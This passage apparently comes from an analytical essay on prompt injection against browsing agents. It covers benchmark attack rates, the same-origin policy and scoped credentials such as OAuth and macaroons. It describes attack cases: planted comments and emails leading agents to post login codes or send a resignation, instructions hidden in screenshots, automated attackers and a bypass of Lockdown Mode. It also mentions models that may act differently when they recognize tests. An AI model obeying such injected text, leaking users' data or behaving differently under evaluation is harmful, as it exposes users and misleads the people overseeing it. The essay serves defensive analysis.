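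The security firm Gray Swan built one such benchmark with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. It selected 1,804 of these attacks that worked on many models and arranged them in 37 scenarios. The attacks are meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment.

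A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. Most of the successes were in computer use, where an agent operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The rate there after 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for coding and zero for tool use. Browsing agents work in much the same way as computer-use agents, so 4.1 per cent is probably the more relevant figure.

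Other companies' models did worse. The best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan ran the tests and Anthropic published the comparison. The Claude models had their usual filters for dangerous requests, but not the extra protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds to its products. In 23 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs, the filters passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This hardly affected the result, since attackers succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

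The benchmark also shows how much a rate depends on the choice of attacks. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported a rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder, but the Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8 per cent for the same model. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8 to 6.5 per cent. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. It had also begun to include cases in which an older model takes over, but the new attacks seem the likelier cause of the increases.

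OpenAI reports somewhat higher rates on its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.77 per cent of attempts. The rates for two other versions, Terra and Luna, were 3.32 and 2.94 per cent. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 97.13 per cent in October, meaning that about 2.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra, a model from September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

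Direct injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, is now much less successful, working against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05 per cent of attempts. The gap matters for browsing agents because their work is largely reading what other people wrote. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. The percentages also cannot be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, because each company uses its own attacks and environments.

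### Following an instruction and finishing the attack

Anthropic measures how often an attacker can get the model to follow an injected instruction, but the attacker usually wants something more, such as a login code or a completed payment. For example, a comment might tell an agent to find a code in the user's mailbox and post it on a forum. The agent opens the mailbox, finds no code and gives up. One test could count this as a successful attack because the agent followed the instruction, while another could count it as a failure because the attacker gained nothing.

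When Hossen's server rejected unauthorized requests, the injected notes still influenced the agents, but the attacks failed. An agent that posted a loose paraphrase of a private message would not count as leaking it under Wang and colleagues' strict standard.

The rate at which agents start to follow injections shows how well the model resists them. The rate at which they finish also depends on the website, the browser and the agent's competence. Incompetence is poor protection, because an agent that gets lost halfway through an attack will also get lost halfway through the user's own task. As developers make agents better at long tasks, agents will presumably complete a larger share of the attacks they start.

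Sometimes an attacker only needs the agent to open a page. Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. If the page exploits one of the unpatched flaws, the attacker could take over the browser itself. A test that treats opening an unfamiliar page as a harmless first step would miss this.

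### Attackers who change their approach

Many benchmarks replay a fixed list of attacks, which makes the tests easy to repeat and the comparison between models fair. But a real attacker can see that one wording has failed and try another. An attack that changes in response to the target's behaviour or defences is called adaptive.

Competitors wrote the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark against particular models and could tailor them to those models' weaknesses. Anthropic explains that the targeted models typically do worse on the benchmark as a result, so it leaves them out of its comparison. That seems fair to the older models, but it means the published rates show how well attacks written for other models carry over to a new one. An attacker who spent a week targeting Fable 5.1 would probably achieve a success rate above 1.0 per cent.

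Leaks also became much more common in Wang and colleagues' tests once a second model refined the attacker's wording. Companies now automate this kind of search. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already scored so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Academic researchers have built automated attackers too, including MUZZLE, an adaptive system for attacking web agents described in Promptfoo's *Adaptive Web Agent Prompt Injection*. MUZZLE needs access only to the running agent or service, not to the model's internal workings, so it is a reasonable stand-in for an outside attacker.

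An automated attacker tries only the kinds of attacks that its developers or its training steer it toward. Anthropic's browser attacker combined techniques known to be effective, so a low success rate is good evidence that an agent resists those techniques and weaker evidence that it resists new ones. When OpenAI described its work on hardening the Atlas browser, it still called prompt injection an open challenge for agents like the one in Atlas.

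Test results are also uncertain because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. The finding wasn't about prompt injection, but if a model is more suspicious of a page because it looks like part of a test, the test will overstate the model's resistance on the real web.

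### From one attempt to a hundred

Anthropic wrote of its browser tests that a 1 per cent success rate "still represents meaningful risk". The arithmetic of repeated attempts helps to explain why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker would reach even odds after 69 attempts. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the chance of a success in 100 attempts to about 10 per cent, but 1,000 attempts would bring it back to 63 per cent.

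Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The table compares the measured rates after repeated attempts with the formula's predictions. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from its February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat, and are for an agent using a graphical interface without added safeguards. The other figures come from the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Success rate of one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
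|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For Fable 5.1, the table uses the more exact rate of 5 successes in 7,124 runs. Because there were so few successes, the match with the formula is weak evidence that the attempts were independent. For the other three models, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than the formula predicts.

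The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one situation in a hundred always fools the agent and the rest never do, so the average success rate is 1 per cent. An attacker who picks one situation at random and tries 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, because the attempts all succeed or all fail. An attacker who tries once in each of 100 randomly chosen situations has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts alone can therefore overstate or understate the risk, which depends on how varied the attempts are.

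An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. An attacker does worse than it predicts if the company notices the attack and blocks it. In the tests of Opus 4.6, added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent. The type of work made a larger difference, since all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment even without safeguards.

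Attackers can also target many people at once. Anthropic's system card gives the example of a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can reach every agent that summarizes them. If agents summarize all thousand inboxes and 1 per cent follow the instructions, the attacker gets ten victims on average. The actual number could easily be zero with one wording and hundreds with another, because many of the agents run on the same model and receive similar requests.

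### Tests that cross from one site to another

An agent undermines the same-origin policy when text from one origin makes it act on another, or when it carries private data between them. Headline success rates for prompt injection also count attacks that do neither. In the Gray Swan benchmark, an agent that deletes files on the user's computer because of a malicious document has failed badly, but it hasn't carried anything between websites. Browser tests can also count attacks that stay within a single origin, such as a review on a shop's page that gets the agent to add an expensive blender to the basket.

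Wang and colleagues' benchmark and Hossen's consent-screen test measure how often attacks cross from one origin to another. Most of their success rates are far higher than those in the newest system cards.

Some of the gap probably reflects progress, since the models named in the two studies, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, are older than the ones with the best results. The number of scenarios also matters. Hossen's attacks succeeded in every undefended run, but these runs repeated just two scenarios. They show that those particular notes worked very reliably, not that any note would. Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios cover a wider range of situations.

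But the cross-site attacks may still work on newer models because they resembled the user's task. A form with a field for a booking number, or a setup guide that links to an approval screen, looks like an ordinary step in the task. An injection telling the agent to ignore its instructions and email a password to a stranger is much easier to recognize. A model could become very good at detecting such obvious injections and still fill in the form. Testing this would require running the cross-site attacks on the newest models with their safeguards on, and reporting separately how often the agent read the private data, carried it to the other origin and submitted it.

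Attack success rates don't count the secrets that agents leak without being attacked. The agents in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment gave away users' secrets without any injected instructions, so a prompt-injection test would have recorded nothing wrong.

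## Has the same-origin policy failed, or is the agent outside its scope?

An agent that types a user's booking number into a stranger's form breaks no rule that the browser enforces. The browser still correctly compares origins whenever a script tries to read another site's page, so the same-origin policy works as a rule about scripts. But the policy is also supposed to let people visit an untrusted site without risk to their accounts elsewhere, and browsing agents are now a large exception to that protection.

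Researchers and companies describe this exception differently. Brave's researchers argue that the policy gives little protection once an assistant acts with the user's authority. Others, including Google's Chrome team, treat the agent as a new thing that needs its own rules. OpenAI compares prompt injection to the online scams people fall for. If that comparison holds, the policy is no weaker than before, since it never stopped people from giving a fraudster a code from their email.

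### Brave's case that the policy no longer protects the user

Two months after publishing the attack on Comet, Chaikin and Sahib wrote in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) that the same-origin policy is "irrelevant" once a web page has taken over the assistant, because the assistant acts with the logged-in user's privileges. They don't claim that browsers have stopped checking origins. An attacker used to need a script, which the browser would confine, but can now direct the assistant with a few sentences of text.

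Calling the same-origin policy "irrelevant" goes too far for the browser as a whole. Without the policy, any page with a script could read the inbox of every visitor who was logged in to their mail. To do this through an agent, an attacker needs a visitor who uses one, an agent that can reach the inbox, and an injection that works. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's claim that the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection seems more accurate because it allows for a partial loss. Their paper still recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington's news service that browser agents "aren't ready for the public". Their project page is milder and advises caution.

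An obvious way to stop a hijacked assistant from using someone's accounts is to deny it access to them. The agent that Brave now offers to early testers works in a separate browser profile, which shares no cookies or logins with the user's everyday one. This protects the user's existing sessions, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks that need them.

### The case for giving the agent its own rules

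In computer security, a principal is a party whose permissions a system checks. Browsers have long dealt with two kinds of principal. A script acts for the origin of its page, while clicks and typing count as the user's own actions. An agent is software, like a script, but browsers have mostly treated its actions as the user's. On this view, the old rules still work, but browsers lack rules for agents.

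Wang and colleagues are close to this position, although they call an agent's leaks violations of the same-origin policy because software transfers the data without the user's authorization. The browser's same-origin check ran throughout their experiments and didn't prevent the leaks.

Some people compare leaks through a hijacked browsing agent with cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker plants a script in an honest site's page. The browser runs the script under that site's origin, so the script can read the site's data and send it away. Security engineers usually treat XSS as the result of a flaw in the website, which its developers can repair, rather than as proof that the same-origin policy is useless. A hijacked agent that leaks a user's email is harder to deal with because no script runs under the mail provider's origin, and the provider has no faulty page to repair.

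Trail of Bits' main recommendation to developers is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Parker (2025) makes a similar argument in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A compromised agent that can act on any site is "effectively a Site Isolation bypass", but an agent has to work across sites to be useful, for example to collect ingredients on one site and fill a shopping cart on another. Chrome therefore tries to limit the agent to origins relevant to its task.

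Browser makers have adapted features to stricter boundaries before. When they moved frames into separate processes, the browser could no longer search a page for a word in the old way, because the page's text was spread over several processes. According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, engineers had to rebuild the feature so that it worked without leaking information between processes.

Unlike a search box, an agent doesn't have one fixed job. In the earlier example, a rule that treated the agent as a script would stop it from copying a delivery date from a shop to a calendar. A rule that treated it as the user would allow this, but would also allow the theft of a login code. Calling the agent a new principal is correct, but someone still has to work out which transfers the user has authorized.

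### Browser extensions as a precedent

Some browser extensions can already read and change pages on every site. An ad blocker, for example, may have permission to work on any page the user opens, including their inbox. Browser makers don't regard this as a breach of the same-origin policy, because the user granted the permission when installing the extension.

Browser makers gave extensions separate rules that draw on the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its job requires. An extension that changes the colours of one news site can ask for access to that site alone. Roesner and Kohlbrenner credit the design of extension systems with reducing, though not removing, the danger from malicious websites. So browser makers have let a powerful program work across origins before, while keeping the policy for everything else.

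The comparison with extensions fails on how the program decides what to do. An ad blocker runs code that its developer wrote before anyone installed it. That code handles a web page's text as data, so a hostile page can take control only if the code has a bug. A browsing agent chooses its next action based on what it reads, so a stranger's comment on a page can redirect it even when all the software works as intended. A reviewer can read an extension's code to find out where it sends data, but an agent's code would show which tools it has and not what a future web page will get it to do with them.

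Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent. The developer of an ad blocker knows in advance what the extension will do and what access it needs, but a general agent's task changes with each request. The agent may need the user's airline and calendar accounts today and their bank account tomorrow, so a permission the user grants once, at installation, has to cover them all.

Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension whose actions are chosen by a language model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner observed it running code inside other origins' frames. An ordinary extension with the same permissions could do this too, but only if its developer had written it to.

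### Is a hijacked agent like a victim of phishing?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve either problem.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) illustrates the comparison with a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, perhaps by claiming that an earlier refund never arrived, and some of the lies will succeed. The employer plans for this by capping refunds and using other systems to flag suspicious messages.

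Some injections read like ordinary office fraud. OpenAI reproduces part of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The sender refers to a meeting the previous Thursday, asks for job descriptions by Wednesday, and says the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such an email because recognizing it is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

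Other injections would fool few people. OpenAI's automated attacker found one in which the user asks Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply, and the agent reads a malicious email along the way and follows its instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. Kohlbrenner describes injections as the attacks one would use on people, "but tailored for machines", and adds that agents still fall for some that people wouldn't.

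People also take longer to deceive. To carry out the Comet attack on a person, a fraudster would have to persuade them to request a login code, fetch it from their mailbox and post it publicly on Reddit. The victim could stop and wonder why at each step. Comet's assistant did all this after one click on a summary button. OpenAI's automated attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Chrome displays a log of the agent's steps so that the user can intervene, but the user then has to watch work they wanted to delegate.

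Attacks on agents also scale differently from scams on people, because an attacker can test an injection on their own copy of a popular agent until it works, then use it on other people's copies, which run on the same model. This testing is getting easier to automate. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker from 2026, found successful attacks in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. But a shared model also helps defenders. When OpenAI discovered a new class of injections in late 2025, it trained a more resistant version of the agent and gave it to every Atlas user, faster than any employer could retrain its whole staff.

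Unlike a phishing message, which its victim has to see, an injection can be invisible even to a careful user. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot in Comet and asked about it, the browser extracted the text and passed it to the model along with the question. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements that a page's code hides from view. But attackers don't always need to hide the text. The Fellou browser showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones.

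An employer can ask a worker who fell for a scam what happened and change their training or access, but after a successful injection, a website's records may show only that the user's account performed the action. Google has partly addressed this in Chrome, whose history marks pages that the agent opened in the background as the agent's actions, according to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). This helps the user or their employer reconstruct events, but it doesn't show the website whether the user or the agent acted.

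The Decoder objects that the phishing comparison shifts responsibility away from OpenAI. It argues that companies can teach people to recognize scams, but that it is OpenAI's job to find a technical fix for prompt injection. The objection has some force, since OpenAI advises users to limit the agent's logins, give it narrow instructions and check its confirmation requests carefully. But in OpenAI's own example of the customer service worker, the employer is responsible and sets the refund cap. For most browsing agents, the developer is best placed to set such limits.

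The comparison with phishing helps explain why a model may never recognize every injection. It is a poor reason to rely on the model's judgement, because people don't rely on judgement alone to avoid phishing. A password manager, for instance, offers a password only on the site it belongs to, which protects users who don't notice a misspelled address. The comparison also doesn't cover leaks in which nobody deceives the agent, such as when BrowserOS copied private text out of a frame while summarizing a page.

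### What the companies say about models and isolation

OpenAI and Google both train their models to resist prompt injection and also set limits outside the model, but with different emphasis. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic security guarantees challenging. It planned to find new attacks before outsiders did and train its agents against them, until users could trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. In March 2026 it predicted that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a human worker, but added that using such a model wouldn't always be feasible or worth the cost.

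According to the same March article, OpenAI doesn't depend on resistance alone because an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that can do harm, such as sending data to a third party. A control on the action can therefore work even after the agent has been fooled. OpenAI went further in June with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that aims to prevent data theft by turning off live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Such limits can also have bugs. In November, researchers used HTML pop-ups to get around Lockdown Mode and reach a user's chat history, and OpenAI had to patch it, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

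Google's Parker calls the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages. Google trains it on known attacks, but a second model can also veto each action it proposes. The second model receives a description of the action but not the page. In an August 2026 article, Berschadski describes the same approach, calls Site Isolation the "bedrock" of Chrome's security and says that Google is extending it to agents.

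Brave also has a second model check the first, but warns that an injection could make the first model produce output designed to fool the checker. This is consistent with Google's claim, which is only that web pages can't poison its checker directly. Still, a model that vetoes actions can make kinds of mistakes that a comparison of two origins can't.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests give some idea of where Microsoft, Mozilla and Perplexity had put their defences by early 2026. Mozilla's were mainly in the browser, which writes the summary prompt and shows it to the user. The prompt doesn't mention the page's frames, so an injection can't make the model reveal their contents. Microsoft's Copilot also seemed to have no information about frames. Perplexity's Comet browser didn't follow the test page's instructions, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute to the model. They conclude that the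 browser otherwise met the conditions for an attack.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, whose research Microsoft partly funded, say the company responded thoughtfully to these findings. Their paper says Mozilla and Perplexity hadn't replied, while the University of Washington's article says Perplexity declined the report.

Outsiders can't always tell whether an agent is unable to do something or merely refuses. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's early tests, Atlas sometimes included text from frames in its summaries even outside agent mode, but in later tests it consistently left that text out. They suspect that the restriction came from the model's training or instructions, in which case a cleverly worded page might undo it.

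### What evidence would separate the readings

Part of the disagreement between Brave and those who want new rules is about words, since both agree that the browser still confines scripts and that a hijacked agent can act across sites anyway. Both could learn from experiments on whether new rules can stop attackers who know them from moving data between sites, while still letting users get their errands done. If rules can do both, the main problem was a lack of rules. If any rules strict enough to stop the attackers also stop the errands, Brave's policy of keeping agents away from everyday logins will look like the better answer.

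Wang and colleagues built a control that stopped every violation in their own benchmark with little loss of usefulness. It asks the user to approve transfers between sites, so its success in practice would depend on how people respond to the requests. Brave decided against asking for permission on each site because, in its experience, frequent warnings with little context teach people to ignore them.

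To test the phishing comparison, researchers could give people and agents the same errands on the same web pages, some with planted instructions. The pages would need to include text that only an agent can read. Researchers would then measure how often people and agents are deceived, and how much each gives away when deceived. OpenAI's prediction would gain support if the newest agents were deceived less often than people. But the comparison would still fail if each deceived agent gave away far more than a deceived person does.

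The effects of the model and the surrounding software are easier to separate, because researchers can change one and keep the other the same. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini in both SeeAct, an older research agent, and BrowserOS, testing 50 pairings of a private source page with a destination. SeeAct leaked data in more than 80 per cent of runs for 32 pairings, and BrowserOS did so for 21. One possible reason for the difference is that BrowserOS's instructions include a warning about prompt injection, which works only if the model follows it.

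In a stricter test, researchers could replace the model with a simple program that does whatever the attacker wants, and leave the rest of the browser as it is. If that program can read a login code in the user's mailbox and post it on Reddit, the user's protection against this theft depends entirely on the model's judgement.

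## Can an agent be given narrower authority than the user's cookies?

Even an agent that obeys every attacker can do only what its credentials permit. A login cookie permits nearly everything the user can do on a site, which is far more than most tasks need. An agent that has to look up one fact could instead use a scoped credential, which permits only specific actions on specific resources, usually for a limited time. The idea is older than the web, and web standards now define most of the mechanisms it needs. How much a scoped credential protects the user depends on which credentials websites accept and what other access the agent has.

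### Capabilities

Most computer systems protect a resource with an access control list, which records who may use it. When a program requests the resource by name, the system checks the list. A program can name any resource, because the name alone doesn't grant access.

Capabilities, which Hardy came to favour, combine the name of a resource with permission to use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this property "no designation without authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished*. In a capability system, the customers of Hardy's compiler would have given it a capability for their output file instead of a file name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have had no capability for it, and so could not have directed the compiler to it.

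Miller and colleagues compare ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for the right people. Someone in that world never chooses which permission to use, so they can't reserve one for a particular purpose. With keys, the compiler could keep its own key for the statistics file and use the customer's key only for the customer's output.

Keys don't help, though, if a deputy tries every key at every door, so Miller and colleagues say it must keep track of what each key is for. A language model can't be relied on to do this, because an injected instruction may cause it to use the calendar key for the attacker's purpose. The harness, which is ordinary software, could instead release each key only for the step that needs it.

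Access control lists also tend to name people, not individual running programs, so a program usually gets all the authority of the person who starts it. Similarly, an online shop has an account for the customer but none for the customer's agent, so the agent uses the customer's account.

A capability can be revoked if it is granted through a forwarder, a small program that passes requests along to a resource. Miller and colleagues use this design to answer the common objection that capabilities can't be taken back. Alice gives Bob access to the forwarder instead of direct access to the resource. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob's capability stops working, and so do any copies he gave to others.

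The web's unlisted links are a rough equivalent of capabilities. Each is an address containing a long secret that opens one page for anyone who has it. An agent given such a link for tracking a parcel could find the delivery date without any login. But anyone who finds the link in a log or a forwarded email can use it too. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) groups such links with cookies as pure bearer tokens, which give unconditional authority to whoever presents them.

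### One delivery date, three credentials

Suppose the user asks an agent to find the delivery date of order 17 and add it to the calendar. If the agent uses the logged-in browser, it opens https://shop.example.com/orders/17 and the browser attaches the shop's cookie. The page shows the date, along with the user's address, the contents of the parcel and perhaps a message from the seller. If that message contains a prompt injection that works, the attacker can use the whole account.

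With a scoped credential, the agent's software would send a request to the shop's application programming interface (API), a service that returns data to programs instead of displaying pages. The credential would let its holder read the delivery date of order 17 for the next ten minutes. The table compares this credential with the cookie and with a broader credential for reading all orders.

| What the hijacked agent tries | Session cookie | Credential for reading all orders | Credential for the date of order 17 |
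|---|---|---|---|
| Read the delivery date | Works | Works | Works |
| Read other orders | Works | Works | Fails |
| Redirect or cancel the parcel | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Buy something with a saved card | Works, unless the shop wants further confirmation | Fails | Fails |
| Change the account's email address | Works, unless the shop wants the password again | Fails | Fails |
| Try again next week | Works if the session is still live | Works if the credential is still valid | Fails |

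These limits hold even if the attacker has completely fooled the model, because the shop's server enforces them. With the narrowest credential, the shop's reply contains only a date, so the agent never reads the seller's message. Narrowing what an agent may read can therefore also reduce the text that a stranger can use to manipulate it.

The attacker could still learn the date if the agent can send it out. The agent also needs access to the calendar. A credential that only allows it to create one entry would keep it from reading the user's other appointments. The calendar service should also block the agent from inviting guests, because it could otherwise send the entry to an attacker as an invitation.

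### How OAuth limits access

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way for one company's software to get access to an account at another company without the user's password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend the same procedure for agents. Applied to the shop, it would run as follows:

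1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the shop's authorization server, with a request for a certain kind of access.
2. The user logs in there and approves the request.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent's software with a temporary code.
4. The software proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software presents the token to the shop's API, which checks it and returns the date.

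In the first step, the software usually describes the access it wants with a scope, a short label the shop has defined, such as "orders.read". In a draft standard, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2023) considers scopes sufficient for a request to read someone's profile. But a scope can't express a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. It also can't single out order 17, unless the shop creates a separate label for every order.

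Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, the finished version of that draft, define Rich Authorization Requests. These replace the label with a structured description. For the delivery date, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "order",
  "identifier": "17",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["delivery_date"]
}
```

Each shop still has to decide what an "order" request may contain, so the formats may differ between shops. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) points out that the standard gives software no way to look up these formats, so developers have to agree on them separately. A developer can do that for one bank, but not for every shop a general-purpose agent may visit. The draft proposes a way for software to discover the formats.

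A second extension, token exchange, lets software trade one token for another. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation, where the shop can't tell the agent from the customer, from delegation, where the token names both. Under delegation, the shop's records show that the agent acted for the customer, and the shop can treat them differently, for example by letting only the customer redirect a parcel. The new token can also be narrower than the old one. The agent's software might exchange a token that covers all orders for one that covers only order 17.

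A third extension, *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues), guards against stolen tokens with proof of possession: the server ties the token to a secret key, and the software signs each request with that key. Like device-bound sessions, this stops a thief who copies the token but not a hijacked agent.

Kasselman and colleagues would also keep every credential away from the model, so that an injection can't make it reveal one. The harness would add the token to a request after the model chooses the action. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes a similar arrangement in which a vault stores the credentials and gives out only handles to them. This too prevents theft of the credentials but not their misuse.

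### Macaroons

With token exchange, the agent's software has to request each narrower token from the authorization server. Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons, which are credentials that the holder can narrow without contacting any server. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature that covers them.

The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the shop has a secret key K and creates a macaroon with a random identifier n. Its first signature is

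s₀ = HMAC(K, n)

Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 17")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time before 18:00")

The agent receives n, the three caveats and s₃. When it presents them, the shop starts from K, repeats the calculation and checks that the result is s₃. It then checks that the request meets every caveat. If the agent deletes the time limit, it needs the signature s₂, which it doesn't have and can't derive from s₃. But anyone who holds s₃ can add another caveat, such as "field = delivery date", and compute s₄.

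This would suit a browsing agent's harness well. The user could approve access to the shop once, and the harness could keep the broad macaroon and derive a narrow one for each task. The narrowing only works if the harness never lets the model act with the broad macaroon.

Macaroons can also contain third-party caveats, which make the credential valid only with fresh proof from another service. For instance, a shop might accept a refund request only with proof that a fraud-checking service had approved it. Because creating a macaroon takes little computation, Birgisson and colleagues suggest that one might last only a few seconds, which reduces the need to revoke it.

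A drawback of macaroons is that only the service that issued one can verify it, since verification requires the secret key. In a talk, Madden (2024) noted that macaroons can carry ordinary OAuth restrictions as caveats, but listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. A harness can't add a caveat such as "order = 17" unless the shop's server knows how to check it, so the shop still has to define its permissions.

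### Proposals for agents

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed a way to combine these parts for AI agents, using three tokens. The first identifies the user and is the kind people already use to log in to one site with an account from another. The second identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A website can check all three before giving the agent access.

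South and colleagues distinguish limiting an agent to certain tasks, such as drafting a financial report (task scoping), from limiting it to certain resources, such as one folder (resource scoping). They argue that resource scoping should be the foundation, because ordinary software can enforce it exactly. Software can easily make a folder read-only, but a rule that recognizes every step of drafting a report is hard to write. Resource limits also still apply if someone tricks the model.

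Few users would want to write such rules themselves, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate them from plain requests. A user might write that the agent may edit anything about a certain project but must stay out of the financial folders. The model would turn this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders for the user to check. South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may mistranslate the request, that the user may overlook the mistake, and that an injection could cause the model to write a rule that grants too much access. They left testing the translation to future work.

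One proposal is to use separate credentials for a person's work and private life, so that a service can refuse to let an assistant use work documents to fill in a personal form. An assistant with only the private credential couldn't open the work documents. But credentials don't control what happens to data after an agent has read it. If one agent has both credentials and has already read a work document, the site with the form can't tell where the agent's text came from.

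South (2025) assesses existing standards in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. South considers them adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one company while its user is present. They fit less well when an agent works across organizations, acts long after its user has left, or passes part of a task to another agent. According to *AI Identity*, when developers use OAuth for such agents anyway, the agent either reuses the user's own token or gets a broad, permanent API key.

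If one agent delegates to another, each step should narrow the permission or at least not widen it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires this and has the website check the whole chain of delegation. Revocation is harder, according to South, because an agent can derive narrower tokens offline and hand them to other agents, and the user may then have no quick way to cancel them all. South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, since an agent can do a lot in the minutes before a token expires.

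South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a particular shopping cart. The signature ties the permission to what the agent may buy, much as a capability does. But for tasks the user authorized in advance, the agent itself can approve any cart that meets the user's conditions. An attacker who knows or guesses those conditions could steer the agent to an overpriced product that meets them.

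Since then, engineers have submitted several internet drafts, which are working documents that lapse after six months unless renewed. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposed that the approval screen name the agent, so that the user consents to that agent in particular. A later version (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) developed the idea further, but the draft expired in February 2026.

Several newer drafts mostly combine existing mechanisms. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines user consent, tokens tied to one resource and one sender, and token exchange that narrows authority, without defining new token fields. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) adds delegation from one agent to the next and a record of what the user agreed to.

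The proposals don't yet agree on where a token should name the agent. South uses the "act" or "azp" field, while Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id". Existing standards don't supply a consistent way to record who is acting for whom, so McGuinness (2026) proposes one in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

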